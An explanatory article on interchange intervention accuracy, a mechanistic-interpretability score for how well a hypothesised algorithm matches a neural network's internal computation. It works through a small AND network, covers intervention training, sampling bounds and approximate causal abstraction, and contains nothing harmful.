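# Interchange intervention accuracy: scoring how closely a neural network matches a known algorithm

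## Algorithms, networks and swapped internal values

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how well a hypothesised algorithm describes what happens inside a neural network. A researcher writes down an algorithm that the network might follow and picks the part of the network that should hold one of the algorithm's intermediate results. The researcher then replaces the value of that part with the value it takes on a different input, and makes the matching replacement in the algorithm. IIA is the share of these replacements after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Researchers use IIA in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research where the aim is to explain trained networks in terms of algorithms a person can follow.

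### A network and an algorithm for the same task

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers, each of which is a list of numbers. The network computes each number in a layer by multiplying the numbers in the previous layer by fixed weights, adding the products, and often applying a simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The numbers computed for a particular input are called its activations. Training adjusts the weights until the network produces the right outputs, but it doesn't label the activations, and a large language model has thousands of them in each layer for every piece of text it processes. Someone with access to the model can print all of them and still not know what procedure the network carries out.

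*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the weights of a network small enough to check by hand. The network computes logical AND, so it should output True only when both inputs are True. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 for True and 0 for False. The one hidden layer has two activations, $h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2$ and $h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$. The network adds them, subtracts 1, and outputs True if the result is above zero.

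| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 + h_2 - 1$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, True | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | True |
| True, False | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | False |
| False, True | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | False |
| False, False | 0 | 0 | −1 | False |

The network is right on all four inputs.

A causal model can represent an algorithm in a form that exposes its intermediate steps, which is needed to compare the algorithm with a neural network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes its value from the values of certain other variables. Input variables depend on no others, output variables affect no others, and the rest are intermediate variables. To run the model, one sets the inputs and uses the rules to compute the other variables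 in order.

An algorithm for AND can have inputs $X_1$ and $X_2$, intermediate variables $V_1$ and $V_2$, and an output $Y$. $V_1$ copies $X_1$, $V_2$ copies $X_2$, and $Y$ is True when $V_1$ and $V_2$ are both True. The copies represent the hypothesis that the network holds each input separately, in different places, before combining them.

A neural network is also a causal model. Its activations are the variables, and its weights determine how they are computed. The network is far more detailed than the algorithm, but the same operations apply to both because both are causal models.

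### Why correct outputs do not settle the matter

Different procedures can compute the same function. To add three numbers, one can add the first two and then the third, or add the last two and then the first. Both procedures give the same answer on every input, so input-output testing cannot distinguish a network that uses the first from one that uses the second.

The procedures behave differently if someone intervenes partway through. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its usual rule, while later variables respond as normal. In the AND algorithm, fixing $V_2$ to True cuts its link to $X_2$, so the output matches $X_1$.

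An interchange intervention, or swap, lets a researcher intervene on a network without knowing in advance which number in $h_2$ would stand for True. The researcher runs the model on one input, the source, and records the value of the chosen part. The researcher then runs the model on another input, the base, overwrites that part with the recorded value, and lets the rest of the computation continue. The recorded value counts as the network's version of the value that the algorithm's variable has on the source. Many interpretability papers call the same operation activation patching or resampling ablation.

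A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab gives an example of a swap for adding three numbers. The base is (1, 3, 5), with sum 9, and the source is (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm that adds the first two numbers first, the intermediate sum is 4 on the base and 9 on the source. Replacing the 4 with the 9 and adding the base's third number gives 9 + 5 = 14. The rival algorithm adds the last two numbers first, so its intermediate sum on the source is 11, and the same kind of swap gives 1 + 11 = 12. If overwriting part of a network with its value from the source changes the output from 9 to 14, that is some evidence that the part holds the sum of the first two numbers.

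The AND network shows how a swap can fail. Suppose $h_1$ stands for $V_1$ and $h_2$ for $V_2$, and we swap the first variable. With (True, True) as base and (False, True) as source, the algorithm combines False with True and outputs False. The network computes 0.05 + 0.55 − 1 = −0.40 and also outputs False. With (False, True) as base and (True, False) as source, the algorithm gets True for $V_1$ from the source, keeps True for $V_2$ from the base, and outputs True. The network, however, computes 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05 and outputs False.

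The two small weights of 0.05 cause this. They make each activation depend mostly on one input and slightly on the other, and on (True, True) the total exceeds the threshold only because of these small contributions. The swap combines two activations that no single pair of inputs produces together, and without those contributions the total misses the threshold. The network computes AND perfectly, but it does not keep the two inputs separate as the algorithm requires.

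Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how the large language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. Their results favour a procedure that adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February, over one that steps round a twelve-month circle, even though the model's activations for months do form a circle. Correct answers alone could not distinguish the two procedures, because both give February. The researchers took the internal state from month questions and put it into plain addition prompts, swapping only a learned part of a middle layer. In over 60% of cases the model then output the ordinary sum, 14 for the August question, or that sum plus 100. It never output a month. Questions that share the answer September but have different sums, 9 and 21, led to different numbers. A procedure that only moved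 round the circle would not have computed those sums. The match with addition followed by conversion is still well short of perfect.

### Decoding a variable does not show that the network uses it

Probing is an older way to look for a variable in a network. The researcher trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the variable's value from a layer's activations. High accuracy means that the activations contain this information, but the rest of the network may not use it.

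*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that encodes a value without using it. The network adds three numbers and has three hidden activations: the first equals the sum of the first two inputs, the second equals the sum of all three, and the third equals the last input. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the first activation doesn't affect the output. A probe can still read the partial sum from it without error, which might lead someone to conclude that the network adds the first two inputs and then adds the third. But when the first activation for the inputs (1, 3, 5) is replaced with its value for (4, 5, 6), the output stays at 9, whereas the two-step algorithm would give 14.

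Trained networks behave similarly. The same paper examines BERT, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Probes could recover the relation between the two sentences' object phrases from nearly every location tested, but swaps showed that the model used it in only a few. *Amnesic probing*, published by Elazar and colleagues in 2021, deletes the decoded information and measures how much worse the model performs. According to the summary in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), they found that a probe's performance need not reflect how important the information is for the task. A probe can also detect something that merely correlates with its target. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech.

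*Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) tested where Llama-3.3-70B represents how expert its conversation partner is. The model played both speakers in 28 research-planning dialogues, with personas at four levels of expertise from high-school student to professor. A probe did best at layer 8 of 80, where it was right 79% of the time against 25% for guessing. But transferring the difference between two dialogues' activations at that layer moved a readout at the last layer by only 1% of the full distance. The same intervention moved it by 86% at layer 36 and by more than 90% at layer 40, where the probe did little better than guessing. The study covered one model and a small set of synthetic conversations, and the final readout was itself a probe. However, the model's own predictions showed a similar pattern, with changes at late layers altering about a third of its five most likely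 next tokens and changes at layer 8 altering almost none.

Activations can also affect a network's output even when probes recover little from them. Lianghuan Huang and Yingshan Chang, in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the activations at the objects' positions flipped the predicted count, though probes recovered little about the count there. Huang and Chang also warn that showing a causal effect does not establish what information the activations carry. Scoring swaps against an algorithm partly addresses this problem, because the algorithm specifies which output should follow each swap, and any other output counts as a failure.

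### Exact causal abstraction

Before any swap, the researcher has to choose an alignment, which states which part of the network stands for which variable. The part can be a single activation, as in the AND network, or several. Geiger, Harding and Icard give a hand-built network that takes four bits. The matching algorithm checks whether the first two bits are equal, does the same for the last two, and then checks whether those two results agree. The result of the first check corresponds to a pair of activations, and it is True exactly when the two activations are equal. An alignment may also leave out parts of the network, and this network has a whole layer with no counterpart in the algorithm.

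Given an alignment, the algorithm is an exact causal abstraction of the network if matched interventions always have matching effects. For an algorithm $A$ with one intermediate variable $V$, a network $N$, and a part $\Pi(V)$ of the network aligned with $V$, the condition is

$$A_{V \leftarrow s}(b) = \kappa\big(N_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\big) \quad \text{for all inputs } b \text{ and } s.$$

The left side is the algorithm's output on base $b$ after $V$ takes the value it has on source $s$. This counterfactual output is the right answer for the network. The right side is the network's output after the same swap in the aligned part. The function $\kappa$ translates network outputs into the algorithm's terms; for the AND network, it turns numbers above zero into True and all others into False. When base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the equation holds if the network's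 ordinary output is correct. When they differ, the network's output must be correct after the swap as well.

With two intermediate variables, as in AND, the equation has to hold for each of them. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a general theory that also covers swapping several variables at once, each from its own source. Its basic requirement is that intervening on the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms gives the same outcome as translating the intervention first and then carrying it out in the algorithm.

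The condition must hold for every pair. If one fails, such as base (False, True) with source (True, False) above, the AND algorithm is not an exact abstraction of the AND network under that alignment.

### From abstraction theory to a percentage

The idea of abstraction between causal models predates its use with neural networks. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), Beckers and Halpern studied when a high-level account of a system, such as one in terms of beliefs and desires, is faithful to a low-level account in terms of neurons. They started from a definition that Rubenstein and colleagues proposed in 2017, but found it too loose because, with suitably chosen probabilities, two completely unrelated models could each count as a transformation of the other. One of their stricter replacements, constructive abstraction, sorts the low-level variables into separate clusters and assigns one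 cluster to each high-level variable. The equation above is a version of this definition for swaps.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, swapped internal values in BERT, a language network. Their task tested whether the network handled the way negation reverses entailment: dancing entails moving, but not moving entails not dancing. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, the relation between the two words that differ, which it reversed if the sentence contained "not". They chose one of 36 candidate locations in BERT and ran about 7 million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of their 2,678 examples. They then looked for groups of examples within which every swap matched the algorithm. The largest group had 98 examples, and the next three had 63, 47 and 37. Groups of that size would almost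 never arise by chance, but the largest contained under 4% of the data. The researchers noted that their search could have missed larger groups, and they described the method as "not yet formally grounded".

The 2021 paper grounded swaps in constructive abstraction. It still reported the size of the largest group of examples in which no swap failed. That group contained 383 of 1,000 examples for the best hypothesis about BERT, and never more than 25 for a simpler network that did poorly on the task. This measure is easy to interpret because the abstraction is exact within the group, but it doesn't count successful swaps outside it.

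In 2022 Geiger and colleagues replaced the earlier measure with a simpler one, interchange intervention accuracy, which is the percentage of all aligned swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. At 100%, the algorithm is an exact causal abstraction of the network. They introduced the measure together with a training method that pushes a network towards a chosen algorithm, and demonstrated the method on the AND network. One training step corrected every failed swap without changing the network's behaviour on the four inputs.

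## How the score is computed

The condition for exact causal abstraction is an equation that either holds or fails for each pair of inputs. In 2022 Geiger and colleagues defined interchange intervention accuracy as the share of pairs for which it holds:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|^2}\sum_{b,\,s\,\in\,\mathcal{X}} \mathbb{1}\Big[A_{V \leftarrow s}(b) = \kappa\big(N_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\big)\Big]$$

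Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible inputs and $|\mathcal{X}|$ is their number. The sum runs over all $|\mathcal{X}|^2$ ordered pairs of a base $b$ and a source $s$. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 if the equation in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. As before, the left side of that equation is the counterfactual output, and $\kappa$ translates the network's output on the right side into the algorithm's terms.

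The pairs are ordered because exchanging the base and the source makes a different experiment. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) gives an example from a language model answering questions with labelled answers. When the source had digits as labels and the base had the original labels, the swap moved the model's answer to the source's answer position in 92% to 96% of pairs. With the roles reversed, it did so in only 45% to 49%, although the model answered 95% of the digit-labelled questions correctly without any swap.

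The sum also includes pairs in which the base and source are the same input. On these pairs alone, IIA would equal ordinary accuracy, as Geiger and colleagues point out in their general theory of causal abstraction.

The choice of $\kappa$ depends on the task. A classifier gives one number for each possible answer, and $\kappa$ returns the answer with the highest number. For a navigation task in the 2022 paper, where the output is a list of actions, a swap succeeded only if the whole list matched. $\kappa$ always discards how close the network came to the right answer. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) compared this all-or-nothing count with a graded score based on the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. When each swap replaced only a few internal values, the two scores agreed within the margin of error. When each swap replaced half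 of the values on average, 67.4% of outputs matched, but the graded score was 57.8%.

### The procedure

To compute the score, a researcher does the following:

1. Choose a variable $V$ in the algorithm and the part $\Pi(V)$ of the network that should hold its value.
2. Draw a base and a source.
3. Run the algorithm and the network on the source. Record the value of $V$ and the activations in $\Pi(V)$.
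4. Run both on the base, overwriting $V$ and $\Pi(V)$ with the recorded values and letting everything after them respond as normal.
5. Apply $\kappa$ to the network's output and check whether it equals the algorithm's output.
6. Repeat for the other pairs, then divide the number of matches by the number of swaps.

The researcher compares the two models only at step 5, by their outputs. Any other intermediate variables in the algorithm take the values that follow from the base input and the swap.

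The algorithm gives the correct answer for every pair, so no one has to label the swaps by hand. Some benchmarks come with these answers already stored. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* describes one with a prepared list of base and source pairs, each with its counterfactual output.

### The 32 swaps in the AND network

The AND network has four possible inputs, so there are 16 ordered pairs of base and source for each of its two variables. Swapping $V_1$ takes $h_1$ from the source and keeps $h_2$ from the base. The network then outputs the source's $h_1$ plus the base's $h_2$, minus 1, which counts as True if it is above zero. The table gives this output for all 16 pairs, with the hidden values in the headings and the failures in bold.

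| Base | Source True, True ($h_1$ = 0.50) | Source True, False ($h_1$ = 0.45) | Source False, True ($h_1$ = 0.05) | Source False, False ($h_1$ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, True ($h_2$ = 0.55) | 0.05 | **0.00** | −0.40 | −0.45 |
| True, False ($h_2$ = 0.05) | −0.45 | −0.50 | −0.90 | −0.95 |
| False, True ($h_2$ = 0.50) | **0.00** | **−0.05** | −0.45 | −0.50 |
| False, False ($h_2$ = 0) | −0.50 | −0.55 | −0.95 | −1.00 |

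The algorithm outputs True when the source's first input and the base's second input are both True. That happens in four of the 16 cells, and the network matches it in only one of them. Both output False in the other 12 cells, so the score for $V_1$ is 13 out of 16.

For $V_2$ the network takes $h_2$ from the source and keeps $h_1$ from the base. No new arithmetic is necessary, because $h_1$ and $h_2$ make up the whole hidden layer. Putting the source's $h_2$ beside the base's $h_1$ gives the same layer as a $V_1$ swap with base and source exchanged. So there are three more failures:

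- base (True, True) with source (False, True), output 0.00
- base (True, False) with source (True, True), output 0.00
- base (True, False) with source (False, True), output −0.05

In total 26 of the 32 swaps match, which gives the 81.25% that Geiger and colleagues report for a network with perfect behaviour.

In all six failures, the algorithm outputs True and the network outputs False. A swap that removes one of the two 0.05 contributions lowers the total from 1.05 to exactly 1.00, and a swap that removes both lowers it to 0.95.

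Four of the six failures therefore give an output of exactly zero, the threshold, and fail only because the network's rule treats zero as False. Changing this detail of $\kappa$ so that zero counts as True would not affect the network's behavior on its four ordinary inputs, since none of them gives zero. But only two swaps would then fail, and the score would rise by 12.5 percentage points to 93.75%.

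The score also depends on how matches are counted. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes IIA as the proportion of input pairs for which the swap matches for every variable in the algorithm, and it requires the match in both directions. In the AND network, the three failures for $V_1$ and the three for $V_2$ fall on six different ordered pairs, so only 10 of the 16 pairs (62.5%) pass this stricter test. Two papers could therefore report an IIA of 81.25% and 62.5% for the same network, algorithm and alignment.

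### Interchange intervention training

The same swaps can serve as training examples. In interchange intervention training, the researcher performs a swap in the network, treats the algorithm's counterfactual output as the correct label, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The quantity to minimise is

$$\sum_{b,\,s\,\in\,\mathcal{X}} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(A_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\; N_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\Big),$$

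where Loss measures how far the network's output is from the label. The formula leaves out $\kappa$. A small change in a weight usually leaves True as True and False as False, so after $\kappa$ there would be no slope for gradient descent to follow.

Geiger and colleagues applied one training step to the AND network, using the swap of $V_1$ with base (False, True) and source (True, False). This is one of the two worst failures. They published the weights before and after:

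| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weights into $h_1$ | 0.45, 0.05 | 0.5012, 0.05 |
| Weights into $h_2$ | 0.05, 0.5 | 0.05, 0.5512 |
| Output weights | 1, 1 | 1.0231, 1.0256 |
| Added constant | −1 | −0.9488 |

One step of gradient descent with the standard logistic loss and a learning rate of 0.1 produces these numbers. Under that loss, an output of −0.05 corresponds to a probability of 0.4875 for True, which is 0.5125 below 1. Multiplying this gap by the learning rate gives about 0.0512. The step adds this amount to the constant, to the weight from $x_1$ into $h_1$, and to the weight from $x_2$ into $h_2$. The output weights rise by 0.0512 times the activation each one multiplies. The two small weights stay at 0.05 because the inputs they multiply were both 0 in this swap.

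The correction to $h_1$ went through the source run, and the correction to $h_2$ went through the base run. In a deeper network, both runs use the same weights below the swapped part, so those weights receive both corrections.

After the step, the swap used for training gives 1.0231 × 0.5012 + 1.0256 × 0.5512 − 0.9488, or about 0.13, which counts as True. The four swaps that were at the threshold now give about 0.18. The highest output among the swaps that should give False is about −0.28. All 32 swaps match, so the score is 100%, and the network still computes AND correctly.

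The small weights of 0.05 are still there, so each activation still depends slightly on the other input, but the total now passes the threshold without that contribution. A score of 100% shows that the mixing no longer changes any output under these swaps, not that $h_1$ has become a pure copy of $x_1$.

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the total loss is zero, the algorithm is an exact causal abstraction of the network. No term in the sum can be negative, so if the total is zero, every term is zero, which means the network's output was right for every pair. The reverse doesn't hold, since the retrained AND network scores 100% while its loss is still positive. The guarantee is also of little practical use with losses of this kind, because they approach zero without reaching it. *CAuSE* (2025), which uses the method to explain classifiers that take several types of input, describes it as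 guaranteeing analogous effects in the two models. The proof supports that claim only at zero loss, so after training one still has to count how many swaps give the right output.

The 2022 paper also tested the method on larger networks. In one task, the input is a grid of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determines which of the other three to read: 0 to 3 means top right, 4 to 6 means bottom left, and 7 to 9 means bottom right. The test grids contained combinations absent from training. A network with ordinary training got 99.1% of the training grids right and none of the test grids. Its IIA was 88.8% on the training grids and 20.6% on the test grids. With interchange intervention training, accuracy on the test grids rose to 93.9% and IIA to 94.9%. Training the same layer so that a simple classifier could read the digits from it left test accuracy at zero and IIA at 20.5%. This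 fits the earlier evidence that a network may hold information without using it as the algorithm does.

More accurate answers did not always raise IIA. For a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the researchers trained the language network BERT on extra sentences made by swapping phrases between examples. BERT then answered perfectly but had a very low IIA. Interchange intervention training brought both accuracy and IIA close to 100% when the researchers aligned the variable with layer 6 or later. On the navigation task, when the test required longer lists of actions than any in training, the method brought IIA to only 4.8%, or 8.5% in combination with another training method.

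The "algorithm" in interchange intervention training can be another neural network. In *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (2022), a small language model learns to imitate a larger one both on ordinary text and after matching swaps of internal activations in the two models. The small model predicted text better than one trained by standard imitation in the same setting. Later researchers have used interchange intervention training to build networks that contain a known algorithm, as test cases for interpretability methods.

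### Several variables and several sources

The procedure so far changes one variable at a time. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, extended the score to swaps that change $k$ variables at once, each with its own source:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|^{k+1}}\sum_{b,\,s_1,\ldots,s_k} \mathbb{1}\Big[A_{V_1 \leftarrow s_1,\ldots,V_k \leftarrow s_k}(b) = \kappa\big(N_{\Pi(V_1) \leftarrow s_1,\ldots,\Pi(V_k) \leftarrow s_k}(b)\big)\Big]$$

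The exponent is $k+1$ because each swap now involves $k$ sources and one base. The parts of the network aligned with different variables must not overlap, or two sources would each supply a value for the same activation.

The algorithm that compares two pairs and checks whether the results agree can also take four objects instead of four bits. A double swap can take the first pair's result from one source and the second pair's result from another. If the first two objects in the first source are equal and the last two in the second source differ, the results disagree, so the algorithm outputs False whatever the base is. The network passes if it also outputs False after the corresponding swap.

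Double swaps provide no new information in the AND network because they replace both hidden activations, so the base can't affect the output. The 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations repeat each of the 16 outputs in the table four times. Twelve of the 64 fail, so the score is again 81.25%. In a larger network, the aligned parts are usually only some of the activations, and the rest still carry information from the base. A double swap then combines values from three inputs, and it can fail even when all the single swaps for each variable succeed.

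A swap can also move a value from one variable to another of the same type. In the handwritten-digit task, Geiger and colleagues put the internal values for, say, the source's top-right digit in the place for the base's bottom-left digit. Without these swaps in training, the network got fewer than 0.1% of the test grids right, and its IIA on those grids was 16.9%.

### Sampling the swaps

Testing every combination is practical only for small tasks. If each of the four objects in the equality task can be one of three shapes, there are 81 possible inputs, which make 6,561 pairs of a base and a source, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources. A set of 10,000 sentences has 100 million ordered pairs and a trillion combinations with two sources.

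Researchers therefore draw a sample. For the equality task with a trained network, the 2023 paper used 19,200 test examples for each algorithm. When the algorithm had two variables, each example swapped either one of them or both, chosen at random. The general definition of IIA allows this because the researcher chooses a probability distribution over swaps, and IIA is the expected share of matches under that distribution. The 2022 formula is the special case in which every pair is equally likely. Other distributions can give the same network a different score.

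Asiaee treats a sampled IIA as an estimate, like the result of an opinion poll. Suppose a researcher fixes the number of swaps $n$ in advance and draws them independently. To be within $\varepsilon$ of the true score with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

$$n \geq \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Estimating the score to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 swaps, and to within 1 point takes 18,445. The required number of swaps is the same whether there are a million possible pairs or a trillion.

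To train BERT, Geiger and colleagues drew 50,000 bases and paired each one with 20 sources, for a million pairs. A test set built this way would hold less information than a million separately drawn pairs, because the 20 pairs that share a base are not independent.

A score of 100% establishes exact causal abstraction when it is computed over all pairs. *PLOT* (2026) notes that a high score on a sample supports the proposed match on the pairs tested but does not by itself establish an exact abstraction. If 1,000 independent swaps all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level.

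The formula for $n$ does not hold if a researcher checks the score as the swaps come in and stops when it looks good. Asiaee recommends intervals that stay valid however often the researcher looks. Versions that account for how much the results vary need far fewer swaps than simple ones. In one test, Asiaee kept 256 of the 512 activations in a layer of a network that recognizes handwritten digits, and the simplified network had an estimated IIA of 99%. Establishing that its score was at least 90% took 1,141 swaps with the simple intervals and 64 with the ones that account for variation. The scores of two other simplified networks differed by 3.3 points. The margin of error was 6.7 points under one method and 1.6 under the other, so only the narrower interval showed a real difference.

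Reporting the best of many alignments creates a similar problem, because the highest estimate is probably high partly by luck. Asiaee's simplest remedy is to divide the permitted error probability $\delta$ by the number of alignments tried. For 100 alignments and a margin of 1 point, the formula then gives about 41,500 swaps per alignment instead of 18,445.

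## What a score below 100% means

The AND network fails six of its 32 swaps, so the AND algorithm is not an exact causal abstraction of it. The same would be true if the network failed all 32, but its score would then be 0% instead of 81.25%. The theory of approximate causal abstraction explains what a partial score means.

### Distance in place of equality

In *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern relaxed the exact definition because high-level models in science rarely fit perfectly. For example, the ideal gas law is slightly wrong about every real gas but is still very useful for predicting and controlling gases.

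Exact abstraction requires the same result from two routes: intervening on the network and then translating, or translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. Beckers and colleagues measure the distance $D$ between the two results and take the largest distance that any allowed intervention produces on any input. When the network and the algorithm have the same inputs, this is

$$d(N, A) = \max_{i,\,b}\; D\big(\tau(N_i(b)),\; A_{\omega(i)}(b)\big)$$

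where $i$ is an intervention on the network, $b$ is the input, $\tau$ translates states and $\omega$ translates interventions. If $d(N, A)$ is at most $\alpha$, the algorithm is an $\alpha$-approximate abstraction of the network. Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives back the exact definition.

In *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the final version of their general theory, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues leave more of the definition to the researcher, who chooses a function that scores how similar the two results are, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that combines the similarity scores into one number. The algorithm is an $\eta$-approximate abstraction if that number is above a chosen cutoff $\eta$.

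IIA is the case where the similarity is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 if they differ, the distribution is over the swaps, and the statistic is the average. Equivalently, IIA is 1 minus the average distance, where the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For the AND network, the average distance is 6/32, or 0.1875.

Other choices can make the same pair of models look better or worse. In an example from the same paper, a detailed model adds two whole numbers, and a coarse model adds only multiples of ten. Suppose the translation rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. For 14 + 23, both routes give 30. For 17 + 25, the detailed model gives 42, which rounds down to 40, while the coarse model adds 10 and 20 to get 30. If all last digits are equally likely, the error is 10 in 45% of cases and zero in the rest, so the average error is 4.5 and the worst is 10. Scoring each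 case 0 or 1 would give 55%. The coarse model is excellent for someone working with sums in the millions, but the 55% score doesn't measure how small its errors are.

### Average and worst case

With a 0-or-1 distance, the worst single swap is uninformative. It is 0 if every swap matches and 1 if even one fails, so it only repeats the test for exact abstraction. Beckers and colleagues also give definitions that average over some things and take the worst case over others. Applied to the AND network, they produce a range of figures:

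| Average over | Worst case over | Share of matches |
|---|---|---|
| all swaps (IIA) | nothing | 81.25% |
| bases and sources | the value given to a variable | 62.5%, for $V_1$ set to True |
| bases | the activation given to the network | 50%, for $h_1$ set to 0.45 |
| nothing | single swaps | 0% |

The second and third rows differ because two activations, 0.50 and 0.45, both count as True for $V_1$. Even the most lenient definition from Beckers and colleagues uses the worst case over the algorithm's interventions, whereas IIA averages over those interventions as well.

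A larger made-up case shows how much an average can conceal. Suppose a task has ten inputs and the algorithm has one intermediate variable. There are 100 swaps, and ten of them fail, so IIA is 90%. The ten failures could be arranged in at least four ways:

| The ten failures | Matches for the worst source | Matches for the worst base | Matches with no real swap (base = source) |
|---|---|---|---|
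| All have the same source | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| All have the same base | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| All have base = source | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| One per base and per source, never base = source | 90% | 90% | 100% |

In the third row, the network disagrees with the algorithm on every ordinary input but still scores 90%. More generally, *Bucketing the Good Apples* points out that IIA does not show how the failures are distributed over the inputs, and proposes a way to look for groups of inputs on which the match is perfect.

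There are good reasons not to judge an abstraction by its worst case. Beckers and colleagues point out that abstractions are often useful because they ignore rare boundary cases. Someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't consider that it could average 70°F with one corner superheated and the rest freezing. A heater with a fan almost never produces that result, so a sensible measure gives it little weight.

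The argument carries over to neural networks only in part. Researchers can set activations exactly, so there is no uncertainty about how an intervention was carried out, but they may not know which inputs the network will meet. An average is informative if those inputs resemble the test inputs, and much less so if an adversary can choose them or if a single failure would have very serious consequences. Geiger and colleagues accept that some domains of inputs may need a perfectly faithful interpretation for safety reasons, while others matter less. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) reports that Zennaro and colleagues chose the worst case for their own measure in 2023. But a worst case is harder to establish than an average, because a random sample of swaps can easily miss the one that fails badly.

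### Comparing answers or probabilities

IIA usually considers only the network's most likely answer, so an answer with a probability of 51% counts the same as one with 99%. This doesn't matter if people always take the model's top answer, but it matters a lot if the model samples its answers, as chatbots often do, because it would then give the 51% answer only about half the time.

The AND network shows that the two kinds of score can move in opposite directions. The standard logistic function turns its outputs into probabilities, so an output of zero means a 50% chance of True. Over the 32 swaps, the network originally gives the algorithm's answer an average probability of 61.4%. The single step of interchange intervention training raised IIA from 81.25% to 100% but lowered this average to 60.8%. The step raised every output, which pushed the six failed swaps just over the threshold but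 also lowered the probability of the right answer in every swap where that answer is False. There are three times as many of these swaps as swaps where the right answer is True.

The KL divergence gets slightly worse too, from 0.497 to 0.502. When the algorithm gives a single answer, this divergence is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to that answer. Interchange intervention training uses the same quantity as its loss.

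Geiger and colleagues treat KL divergence, differences in probability and IIA as versions of the same approximate measure. Beckers and colleagues deliberately don't specify a distance, because two researchers may care about different features of the same system. For people who worry only about serious errors, they also define a version that measures the probability that the distance reaches some threshold $\beta$. For example, if a network estimates drug doses, a researcher could count only the swaps after which the dose is wrong by more than 10%.

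### Scoring variables singly or jointly

An algorithm with several variables can score well on each one separately and still be wrong about how they work together. Suppose a network and an algorithm each store four copies of a yes-or-no input. The network outputs True if at least two copies are True, while the algorithm requires at least three. When one copy is swapped, at least three still match the base input, so both output the base input's value and IIA is 100%. When two copies are swapped and both sources differ from the base, two copies are True and two are False, so the network outputs True and the algorithm outputs False. With two independent sources, this happens in a quarter of cases, so IIA for double swaps is 75%.

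Redundant copies can hide worse mistakes. A network might hold five copies of the answer to "is $x$ between 5 and 10?" and output the majority. In a rival algorithm, two variables check only whether $x$ is at least 5, two check only whether it is at most 10, and one checks both. The algorithm outputs True if at least four of the five are True. No single swap can change either model's output, so IIA is again 100%, although the algorithm misdescribes four of the five copies. Beckers and colleagues allow interventions on any set of variables because variables sometimes act together.

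*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) defines an interchange abstraction, which must hold under joint swaps that give any number of separate groups of variables values from different sources. This is still weaker than constructive abstraction, because it covers only internal values that some real input produces. In the AND network, $h_1$ is always 0, 0.05, 0.45 or 0.50, so no swap can test what would happen at 0.30. A perfect score on single swaps is an even weaker condition. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* notes that checking only the outputs can also miss errors in the intermediate variables.

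Scores from single swaps only set limits on the share of input pairs that pass for every variable. If each of $k$ variables scores $p$, that share can be anywhere from $1 - k(1-p)$ (or zero, if that is negative) to $p$. It is highest when the variables fail on the same pairs and lowest when they fail on different ones. In the AND network, each variable scores 81.25% and 62.5% of pairs pass for both, which is the lowest share possible. For ten variables that each score 95%, the share could be as low as 50%.

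### When one value covers different internal states

Some failures come from variables that are too coarse. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, study abstractions that discard details with a causal effect. In their example, an insurance company sells two cheap plans, and claims succeed 90% of the time under one and 10% under the other. An analyst who labels both plans "cheap" can't say what would happen if a customer got a cheap plan, because the result depends on which plan it is. Most definitions of abstraction rule this out by requiring that two detailed states share a high-level value only if they have the same downstream effects. Xia and Bareinboim call this requirement the abstract invariance condition.

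The AND network breaks this condition. With $h_2$ at 0.55, setting $h_1$ to 0.50 gives True and setting it to 0.45 gives False, yet both activations count as True for $V_1$. An algorithm that gives only one answer for "$V_1$ is True" will be wrong about one of them. Giving each variable four values, one for each activation, would allow a 100% score, but the output rule would then be a table with 16 entries, and the algorithm would explain very little.

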